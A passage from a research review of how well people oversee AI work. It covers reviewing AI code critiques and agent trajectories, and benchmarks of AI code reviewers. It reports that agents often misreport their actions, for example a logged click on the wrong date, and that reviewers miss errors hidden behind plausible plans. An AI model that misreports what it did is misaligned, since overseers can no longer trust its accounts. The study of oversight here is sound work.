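If the critic's quality is the main cause, newer models should help developers find more serious bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests on small Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. On bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. All five AI reviews of it raised an assumption about sorting but judged the implementation correct. A developer who followed those reviews would check the sorting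 and might never question the method.

These tests are tiny and involve no human reviewers, but they suggest that the 42% figure from GPT-4 is out of date for common bugs. They also suggest that steering reviewers could still do harm with one kind of bug.

### People end up close to the AI's score

*Confirmation bias* reports a similar pattern when people judge answers to questions. In its first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban. They guessed, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

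People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done significantly better, at 75%, by always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made no significant difference overall, though people who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent.

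People had much more time in the second study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a checklist written by GPT-4, which showed them where to look, as a critique does.

GPT-4's list of suggestions didn't help: people who had it got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would move a non-expert's research forward, so a better list might have helped.

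Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers suspect that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, someone checking a translation might confirm that one phrase is correct and take this as support for the whole translation. A code reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that a comment describes a library correctly and then accepting the comment's conclusion about the bug.

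Ten other people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer without the list. If each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being correct, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The narrower spread suggests that people who saw GPT-4's answers mostly gave the same ones. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people with AI help, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but seeing the AI answer seems to have made people's answers more alike, much as GPT-4's reviews led developers to comment on more of the same lines.

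Participants in both studies recorded a guess before they saw the AI's answer, and many still followed the AI when it was wrong. The plan to show developers the AI review second may therefore not stop them from doing the same. But the participants' first guesses took little effort and were only slightly better than chance. A developer who has just finished reviewing a program has much better grounds for disagreeing with the AI.

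### Evidence without a verdict

Some forms of help mislead people less than others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people to judge whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least sure, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better.

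The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of the checker's output for these uncertain sentences. Search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% where the checker's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, people given this evidence were 64% accurate, compared with 62% for unaided people. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the checker was right but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

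A code critique resembles the second kind of help, because it claims that the code has a fault and argues for that claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that people may always defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation. For code, the equivalent of a quotation might be a failing test or the program's output for an unusual input. Jain and colleagues didn't study code, so this would need its own experiment.

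The best result came from accepting the checker's verdict wherever it was confident and having several people, aided by search results and quotations, vote on the rest. This gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the checker alone. In the code experiments, however, people had to review everything, including the parts where the critic was reliable.

The benefit of help disappeared as raters improved. By a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations and search results no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than no help. The professional developers may likewise have had little to gain from an AI review, since they could already find more of the planted issues than GPT-4 could.

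## How well people find errors in agent trajectories

In the experiments so far, the reviewers read an answer or a program. Someone who checks an agent's work may also have to read what the agent did along the way, where small errors are easy to miss. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

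Magentic-UI displays a plan, a description of every action, screenshots, short summaries of groups of steps and a final answer. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it or take over the browser while it worked. Many of the results were still wrong:

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
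| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one failure with the pizza came from a participant who had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart held only two. The recipe count is lenient. Only one of the ten lists was fully correct, but the researchers accepted three incomplete ones as reasonable, and one participant noticed an error and decided it didn't matter.

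The aquarium task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who would visit four times a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

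### Summaries, displays and critiques

A summary is a shorter account of a run. A display rearranges the record, for instance as a diagram, so that a reviewer can find things more easily. A critique is a claim that something specific is wrong. In the earlier example, an agent fixed a shop's software but also emptied the live order table. A summary of that run might read "reset the database and ran the tests." A display might include the deletion as one box among thirty. A critique would be a comment on the deletion, such as "this deletes real orders, which nobody asked for."

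In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a finished run:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Cited evidence:** a short text that justifies the answer, with links from its phrases to annotated screenshots.
- **Requirements and assumptions:** a checklist of conditions that the result has to meet, followed by choices that the agent made without being told. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent searched for Friday trains. In a task about museum memberships, one assumption was that the visitors would bring no guests.

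Participants judged three results in each format, two wrong and one correct. They could also open the agent's full record.

| | Flowchart | Cited evidence | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct results judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Mean time per result, in minutes | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so the best and worst formats are only six judgments apart. Each format had its own tasks, and one unusually easy or hard task could account for much of that difference. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer. People took longest with the checklist and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited evidence. Some of the checklist's success may come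 from this extra reading.

The checklist is the closest of the three formats to a critique. It breaks the result into claims that a reviewer can verify one at a time, and an unmet requirement serves as a comment that something is wrong. One participant preferred the checklist because it listed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two formats conveyed unjustified confidence in the result.

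But the researchers wrote these lists by hand, without a critic, and followed the agent's own account of the run. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list marked it as met. Agents often misreport their actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three commercial and open-source agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action performed. In one case, the log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. A checklist based on the log would mark the date as correct, whereas a good critic would compare the log with the screenshot.

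The 65% is therefore a poor guide to how well people would do with a model's critique. A model might write worse requirements than the researchers did, but it might also catch false reports that they deliberately left in.

### A display that made people faster and more confident

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display built around the checklist with 12 new people. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant step and screenshot. The researchers again wrote the lists by hand and repeated any false reports from the trajectory in them.

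Each participant judged eight finished runs, four with the new display and four with the ordinary record and its screenshots. Half of the results were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each run.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
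| Mean time when rejecting a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a correct result, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and averages the paper reports. Participants were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they rejected no correct results, compared with two with the ordinary record. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results in each condition.

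Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as effect sizes, measured by Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual values), with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For example, participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation of individual times was about 62 seconds, so the difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation. After the correction, *g* is −0.65, where the minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on confidence in missed errors was 0.85.

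With 12 people, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made people moderately worse or much better at judging results. The interval for time runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, which includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. That last calculation uses 11 judgments in each condition and treats them as independent, though some people made several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

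If the effect on confidence is real, it is a serious drawback. With the ordinary record, people were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong results they accepted than in the correct ones, so a company could use their confidence to decide which results to send to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about as confident in the wrong results as in the correct ones.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed, because they are easy to see and some were false. A checklist can also limit where people look, as GPT-4's comments did for the code reviewers. But the test may have understated the display's benefits, because many participants carried out the task themselves in the browser, which could have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use.

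### Why a sensible-looking process is persuasive

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong result, they most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent had visited the website and the directory of people in a logical way. Another wrote that the steps followed logically from the plan, "so I would believe it is correct."

An agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. In the aquarium task, a sensible plan is to look up the ticket prices, add them up for four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. The plan looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. As an invented example, suppose half of an agent's results are wrong, and a reviewer would find the plan sensible in 95% of the runs with right results and 85% of the runs with wrong ones. Seeing a sensible plan should then raise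 the reviewer's estimate that the result is right only from 50% to 53%.

The flowchart may have done worst for this reason, since it mostly displayed the plan. One participant said that it couldn't reveal an error unless a whole step rested on a wrong assumption. But looking at the process helped people notice missing steps. In a task that depended on whether reviewers had children, one participant saw that the agent had never read the reviews to find out, and correctly rejected the result. People also became disoriented without the process, and found it hard to fit the separate items of the checklist into an account of what the agent had done.

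Supporting evidence could mislead people too. Some participants accepted a wrong result because they could see a source for everything they had thought to check. In the third study, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed an error elsewhere. Those checks are easy and give a clear answer, so a reviewer who does several of them may feel thorough without looking at the step that failed.

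Professional developers use similar shortcuts. In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers seldom watched an agent work, and when they did, most only skimmed its log. Several reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said they looked at the plan and the final result but didn't care what the agent did in between. Others trusted agents more in areas they knew little about, because they had no way to judge the work. One gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

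Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly what the code did. This takes a lot of work, since an agent that fixes one problem may also change other code, and the developer then has to read everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to this workload, not laziness. Most of the developers gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company. The interviews show that developers take shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss as a result.

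### Errors that a diagram can expose

A diagram can work better when an error changes the structure of the run. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's record into a diagram of connected steps. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs, and can run it again. Twenty regular users of agents judged whether an agent had completed office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. They judged some runs using only a chat window with a checklist of steps and the final output, and others using the diagram as well.

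With the diagram, participants judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions. Without it, they did so in 7 of 23. The gain depended on the error:

| Error in the run | Correct judgments without the diagram | Correct judgments with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a résumé as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The user's prompt mixed up where relevant and irrelevant articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
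| The user's prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram directly showed the two errors in the prompts. For the books, it branched to two sheets when the task called for three, and participants could see that one was missing. For the résumé, the diagram had the right steps in the right order, but the agent made an error of judgment within one of them, which the diagram didn't show. The flowchart had the same limitation. For the customer reviews, the diagram showed the error as a missing connection between the old reviews and the step that should have filtered them out, but most people overlooked it.

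The overall improvement is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct judgment are about 14 times higher with the diagram, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 100 times.

A more basic problem is that every run participants judged contained an error, so the diagram could have improved their results just by making them more suspicious. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided this by including runs without errors.

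Wu and colleagues' comparison also favored the new interface more than the comparison in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study did. In that third study, people could read the full record in both conditions, and the new display only made it easier to use. Wu and colleagues' diagram gave people information about individual steps that the chat window didn't contain.

How people used the information mattered too. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the prompt, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output did so in 1 of 10. One participant accepted the résumé result because three résumés had gone in and three rows had come out. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to judge correctly, so telling everyone to compare sources might not help as much.

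### What happens between checking and fixing

Reviewers who try to check an agent's work can still fail at several points. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people doing short Python tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed an automatic check, and sometimes it passed the check but contained an inserted bug. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

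This is closer to code review than to reading a long trajectory, because the bug was in one short function. But the detailed record of what participants did makes it possible to see where they went wrong. They fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 tasks. The other 43 broke down as follows:

| How the participant failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
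| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the bug but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the bug but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge would reveal the error. A participant had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, see that the balance wasn't zero, and recognize that as a bug.

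In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the bug. A critique seems most likely to help in these cases, because a reviewer who read "refunds aren't subtracted" would know exactly what to test. It might also help someone who has the evidence but misreads it. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test whether critiques help, and a false one could also lead a reviewer to test the wrong thing.

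Participants seldom realized that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the difference is presumably the time it takes to fix a bug. Ratings of thoroughness were also somewhat informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden bug and missed the other, the average rating was almost a point higher for the task where they fixed the bug.

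Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as evidence that they didn't need to read the code. This is risky, since all of the hidden bugs passed the check. People who knew Python better fixed more of these bugs. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

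People may also become more careful after they see an agent fail, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden bug came directly after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. Participants' overall success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. They remained almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

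### Finding facts and feeling informed

Two other studies tested displays for long records, but neither measured whether people found errors. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about an agent's runs, such as how long it had spent on a step or which files it had produced. People took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the new display, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing one.

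These are useful gains, but the participants knew from the quiz what to look for and where to find it. A reviewer looking for errors has no such list of questions. In the aquarium task, the difficulty was thinking to ask whether the agent had found the youth price. Someone who asks that can probably answer it within a minute or two using either display.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs. Fourteen researchers each submitted two research questions, and an agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each, producing or collecting about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. Each researcher reviewed one run in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer and the other in Atlas, which adds a tree of the agent's decisions, including the directions it postponed or ruled out.

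With Atlas, participants reported understanding the agent's decisions much better, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload. All of them also felt more confident about what to do next. The ordinary log contained the same postponed and rejected directions, but people had trouble finding them there. Some participants found Atlas and the log equally useful for questions that required scientific judgment, such as whether the findings contradicted one another.

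Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings don't establish that people checked the work more accurately. Self-reports are particularly weak evidence here, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also became more confident with a better display but still accepted as many wrong results. Atlas helped at least one person, however, when six participants used it for their own work for about a week. That participant had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the decision tree showed that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset.

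### Checking before the run ends

A long run may be easier to review in parts. The eight participants in Zhou and colleagues' study mostly disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually read from the beginning until they found the first bad step, then told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the rest.

Participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings in which it wasn't clear whether a choice was wrong, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transportation. In the other three, which involved a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself later.

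Zhou and colleagues developed a mathematical model to decide when an agent should stop and ask for a check. If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps is entirely correct with probability *pⁿ*. At 90% per step, five steps are all correct 59% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time the check takes to the expected time to find an error, redo the affected steps and finish the task. It then selects the checkpoints that give the lowest total.

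Suppose a ten-step run takes 20 seconds per step and goes wrong at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. With a check after step 5, it redoes only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. If the error comes at step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the earlier check only adds time.

An experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent showed the same pattern. Checks during the run cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). They saved about 29% when the error came early and almost nothing when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Four fifths of the participants preferred checks during the run to a single check at the end.

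But the experiment measured time, and the model assumes that people recognize an error when they check. Once a user approves a checkpoint, the model treats all the earlier steps as correct. If people miss errors as often as they did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, they will approve many flawed checkpoints, and later searches will start after the mistake. Shorter sections should be easier to judge, since there is less to read and people took 38% less time for each check, but the experiment doesn't show whether people also miss fewer errors.

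### Model-written critiques of trajectories

None of these studies compared the judgments of people given a model's critiques of trajectories with those of unaided reviewers. A language model generated Wu and colleagues' diagrams, but they showed what the agent had done without identifying errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklists marked some requirements as unmet, but people had written the checklists.

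AgentGUI includes a model that is closer to a critic. It splits the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's record and files, and reports which criteria the agent has met. The report goes back to the agent so that it can continue working. In one test, this raised a small agent's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the automatic scoring checked only whether the required files existed. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the reports help a person judge a run.

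A proper test would give every reviewer the full record, with or without a critique, and measure how confident they are in each judgment. The critiques should contain the critic's natural mistakes, because people may find false comments about a trajectory harder to dismiss than false comments about a short program they can run. In the aquarium task, a reviewer could quickly confirm from the record that the agent had estimated the youth price. But if a critic claimed that the agent had overlooked a cheaper ticket, the reviewer would have to search the web to check.

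## Tests of AI code reviewers against known bugs in whole repositories

A critic reviewing a real pull request may have to search thousands of files, most of them irrelevant. In 2024, CriticGPT reviewed only one short program at a time. The most realistic recent test is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues built from the history of 98 open-source projects. The best agent listed the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of reviews. Whether that is good enough depends on which bugs it misses and how useful its other comments are.

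### Where the known bugs come from

CRBugBench has 1,000 public tests, each with one known bug. Human reviewers caught 500 of these bugs before the team merged the change. Yang and colleagues found these 500 by collecting review comments that led to code changes, then having a language model discard comments that weren't about bugs, such as those on style or naming.

The other 500 bugs got past the reviewers and were reported and fixed later. The researchers traced each of these bugs to its source by taking the lines that the fix changed or deleted and checking the project's version history for the pull request that had last touched them. Suppose the shop's monthly report shows sales on days without orders, and a developer fixes it by changing a line that returns zero. The history shows which pull request added that line, and the agent's task is to review that pull request.

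The tracing can identify the wrong change, such as one that only reformatted the line, so a language model checked each match. Tracing also fails for fixes that only add lines, because there is no old line to look up. The later bugs therefore probably include too few forgotten checks and other omissions. The researchers examined 40 bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real and detectable with the information available.

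The agent receives the project as it was before the change, plus the change itself with its title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It can search the files and run code, and it writes a list of comments with the most severe first. Three language models then vote on whether any comment describes the known bug. Their verdicts agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 40 reviews.

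### Recall at five comments

Recall at five comments is the share of reviews in which the agent identifies the known bug in its first five comments. The order of those five comments doesn't affect the score. Yang and colleagues also report results for other comment limits.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those found later, which average to 71.9%. A review cost about $3 and took about 10 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. The averages for several models are:

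| Model | First comment | First 3 | First 5 | First 10 | Comments per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 63% | 72% | 77% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 54% | 57% | 59% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 53% | 56% | 58% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 2.3 | $1.22 |

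Part of the improvement comes from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 usually stopped after about two comments, so the limit of five hardly affected it, while Opus 5 wrote about six. For someone who reads only the first comment, the gain over those five months is 6 percentage points instead of 24. Length doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because when the researchers prompted Opus 4.8 to be more comprehensive, it wrote 4.7 comments per review and still caught only 64%.

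### Private code

Yang and colleagues made another 800 tests from two private repositories at one large company. The repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects. The four models they tried on the private code did up to 25.5% worse than on public code.

The 25.5% drop on private code is probably in percentage points, because the paper also describes a rise in recall from 58.3% to just over 64% with a better prompt as a gain of 5.8%. A model that scored 60% on public code would score about 35% on private code if the drop is in points, but about 45% if it is relative.

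The models scored lower on the private bugs partly because only 23% of them were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the public ones. This accounts for about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have lacked knowledge of the company's systems. The public scores may be too high if the models saw some of the public projects' later fixes in their training data, which certainly did not include the private code.

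### Which bugs the agents miss

The researchers fitted a statistical model that compares otherwise similar cases to see which features of a change make a bug harder to catch. The table converts their estimates into the chance that an agent catches a bug it would otherwise catch 50% of the time.

| Feature | Chance of catching the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 66% |
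| The change includes one more kind of file, such as tests or settings | 44% |
| The change is much larger (by one standard deviation) | 37% |
| The change is a bug fix instead of a new feature | 34% |
| The bug affects usability instead of basic function | 31% |

These are associations, so splitting a large change in two wouldn't necessarily help by the amount in the table. Programming language and repository size made no measurable difference. The result for bug fixes is less obvious than the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents focus more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break.

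When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Six of the strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and described the bug correctly in 56.2%. So in about 15% of runs the agent read the faulty file but didn't comment on it, and in another 24% it commented on the file but didn't correctly identify the bug. Those comments could mislead a reader into assuming that the agent had checked the rest of the file.

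Finding some of the missed bugs required knowing how distant parts of a project fit together or how an outside library behaves. In other cases, the agents trusted a false description. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both explained what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

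Running the code might have exposed some of these mistakes, but agents spent only about 8% of their steps doing so. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, which occasionally helped. On one task it installed the development tools and proved that a required file was missing from the finished program. On another, for the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and found that the new code worked on only two of the nine it tested. The yt-dlp case also shows that internet access wasn't fully restricted, although an AI-assisted audit found no cheating.

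### What more computing buys

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to catch more bugs. The simplest was to ask agents for a comprehensive list of problems instead of only the important ones, as the standard prompt did.

| Change | Model | Recall at five comments | Cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a comprehensive list | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% → 64% | 1.1 times |
| Ask for a comprehensive list | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% → 63% | 0.9 times |
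| Ask for a comprehensive list | Claude Opus 5 | 72% → 71% | 1.1 times |
| Have a second agent improve the review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% → 60% | 2.1 times |
| Combine five separate reviews | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% → 62% | 5.5 times |
| Let a lead agent send out helpers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% → 58% | 3.6 times |
| Raise reasoning effort from lowest to highest | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% → 57% | 23 times |

The new prompt did at least as well as any arrangement of several agents and cost much less. It didn't help Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews. Reasoning effort had the largest effect, but that result comes from Luna, a cheap model that started at the lowest setting.

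The dollar cost doesn't include the time people spend reading the comments. With the new prompt, Opus 4.8 wrote about 190 more comments per 100 reviews and put about 6 more known bugs in the top five. The extra comments are well worth the time to read if the others were mostly about real problems, but a busy team might be better off without them if the others were mostly false alarms.

### The comments that don't match a known bug

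At most about one in eight of Opus 5's comments on CRBugBench were needed to catch the known bugs. The rest may point out other real bugs, nitpick, or describe bugs that don't exist. CRBugBench can't show how many are of each kind, because it doesn't penalize hallucinated bugs. It also can't measure how often a model rejects good code, because every test contains a known bug. Researchers have used other benchmarks, mostly with older models, to try to find out how many of a reviewer's extra comments are valid.

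Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest human check of model comments, in *AACR-Bench*. They collected 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests, then had six models review the same changes. More than 80 software engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments and confirmed 1,114 additional issues. About half of the comments therefore didn't add a valid issue, though some of those may have repeated an issue that a human reviewer had already raised.

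Zhang and colleagues then scored models against the combined list of 1,505 issues. The results depended heavily on how the model worked:

| Model and method | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet as an agent | 10.1% | 39.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reviewing each block of changes separately | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reviewing each block of changes separately | 47.1% | 7.0% |

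The same Claude model could be fairly precise but miss nearly all the issues, or catch four times as many but make them hard to find among its other comments. The precision figures are probably too low, because a correct comment counts as wrong if the issue isn't on the list. Of the 1,505 issues, 1,027 were each detected by just one of the six models, which suggests that another model would have added more. The catch rates may be too high, because all the tested models had also helped write the list.

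Some researchers combine precision and catch rate into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) raised F1 by up to 43.67% by having a model merge several reviews and discard points it classified as wrong. Their 1,000 pull requests include some in which they found nothing that needed changing, so an agent can lose credit for criticizing good code. But similar F1 scores can hide large differences between methods. Claude's two results in the table have F1 scores of 16% and 14%, although one method produces about twenty times as many comments as the other.

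AI reviewers score much higher when their comments are judged on usefulness than when they are checked against a list of known bugs. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to sort comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise. When GPT-5.2 reviewed each change once, it caught 27% of the bugs, and 84% of its comments were useful. When it was prompted to look again for bugs it had missed, it caught 33%, but only 66% of its comments were useful.

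This trade-off disappeared in the second version of the benchmark, which Pereira and colleagues published eight months later. In that version, looking again raised both the catch rate, from 29% to 33%, and the useful share, from 86% to 90%. I would not rely on the usefulness figures from either version.

The result depends too much on the judge. For one set of GPT-5-mini reviews, three AI judges rated 37%, 75% and 96% of the same comments useful. The judges were told to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful. They received a description of the known bug but not the code under review, so they couldn't reliably recognize a hallucinated bug.

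A reviewer's useful share also shows little about what it misses. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, had a useful share of 78% in the second version but caught only 8.1% of the known bugs.

### Why matching human comments is a weak standard

Many benchmarks avoid judging each comment by treating what human reviewers wrote as the right answer. In AACR-Bench, people had raised only 391 of the 1,505 confirmed issues, about a quarter, so under this method a critic would have lost credit for correctly finding any of the others. The six models had independently raised only 31 of those 391.

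Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more objective in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* by turning human reviewers' comments into automatic tests. A coding agent revises a change using a review tool's comments, and the tool gets credit if the revised code passes. Four tools each passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, and together they passed 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% only because the researchers kept just the comments that had led the coding agent to pass.

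Two of the researchers checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 77 of them (84%) useful, so the low scores don't mean that the tools wrote bad reviews. The tools had mostly raised valid points that differed from the human reviewers' points. They commented more on unusual inputs and missing tests than the human reviewers did, and less on design and documentation.

Some of the human comments also depend on a project's own conventions. One reviewer asked for a particular way of detecting whether a program was running in Google Colab, because the rest of the project did it that way. An outsider could hardly have guessed that convention, and the code wasn't faulty without it.

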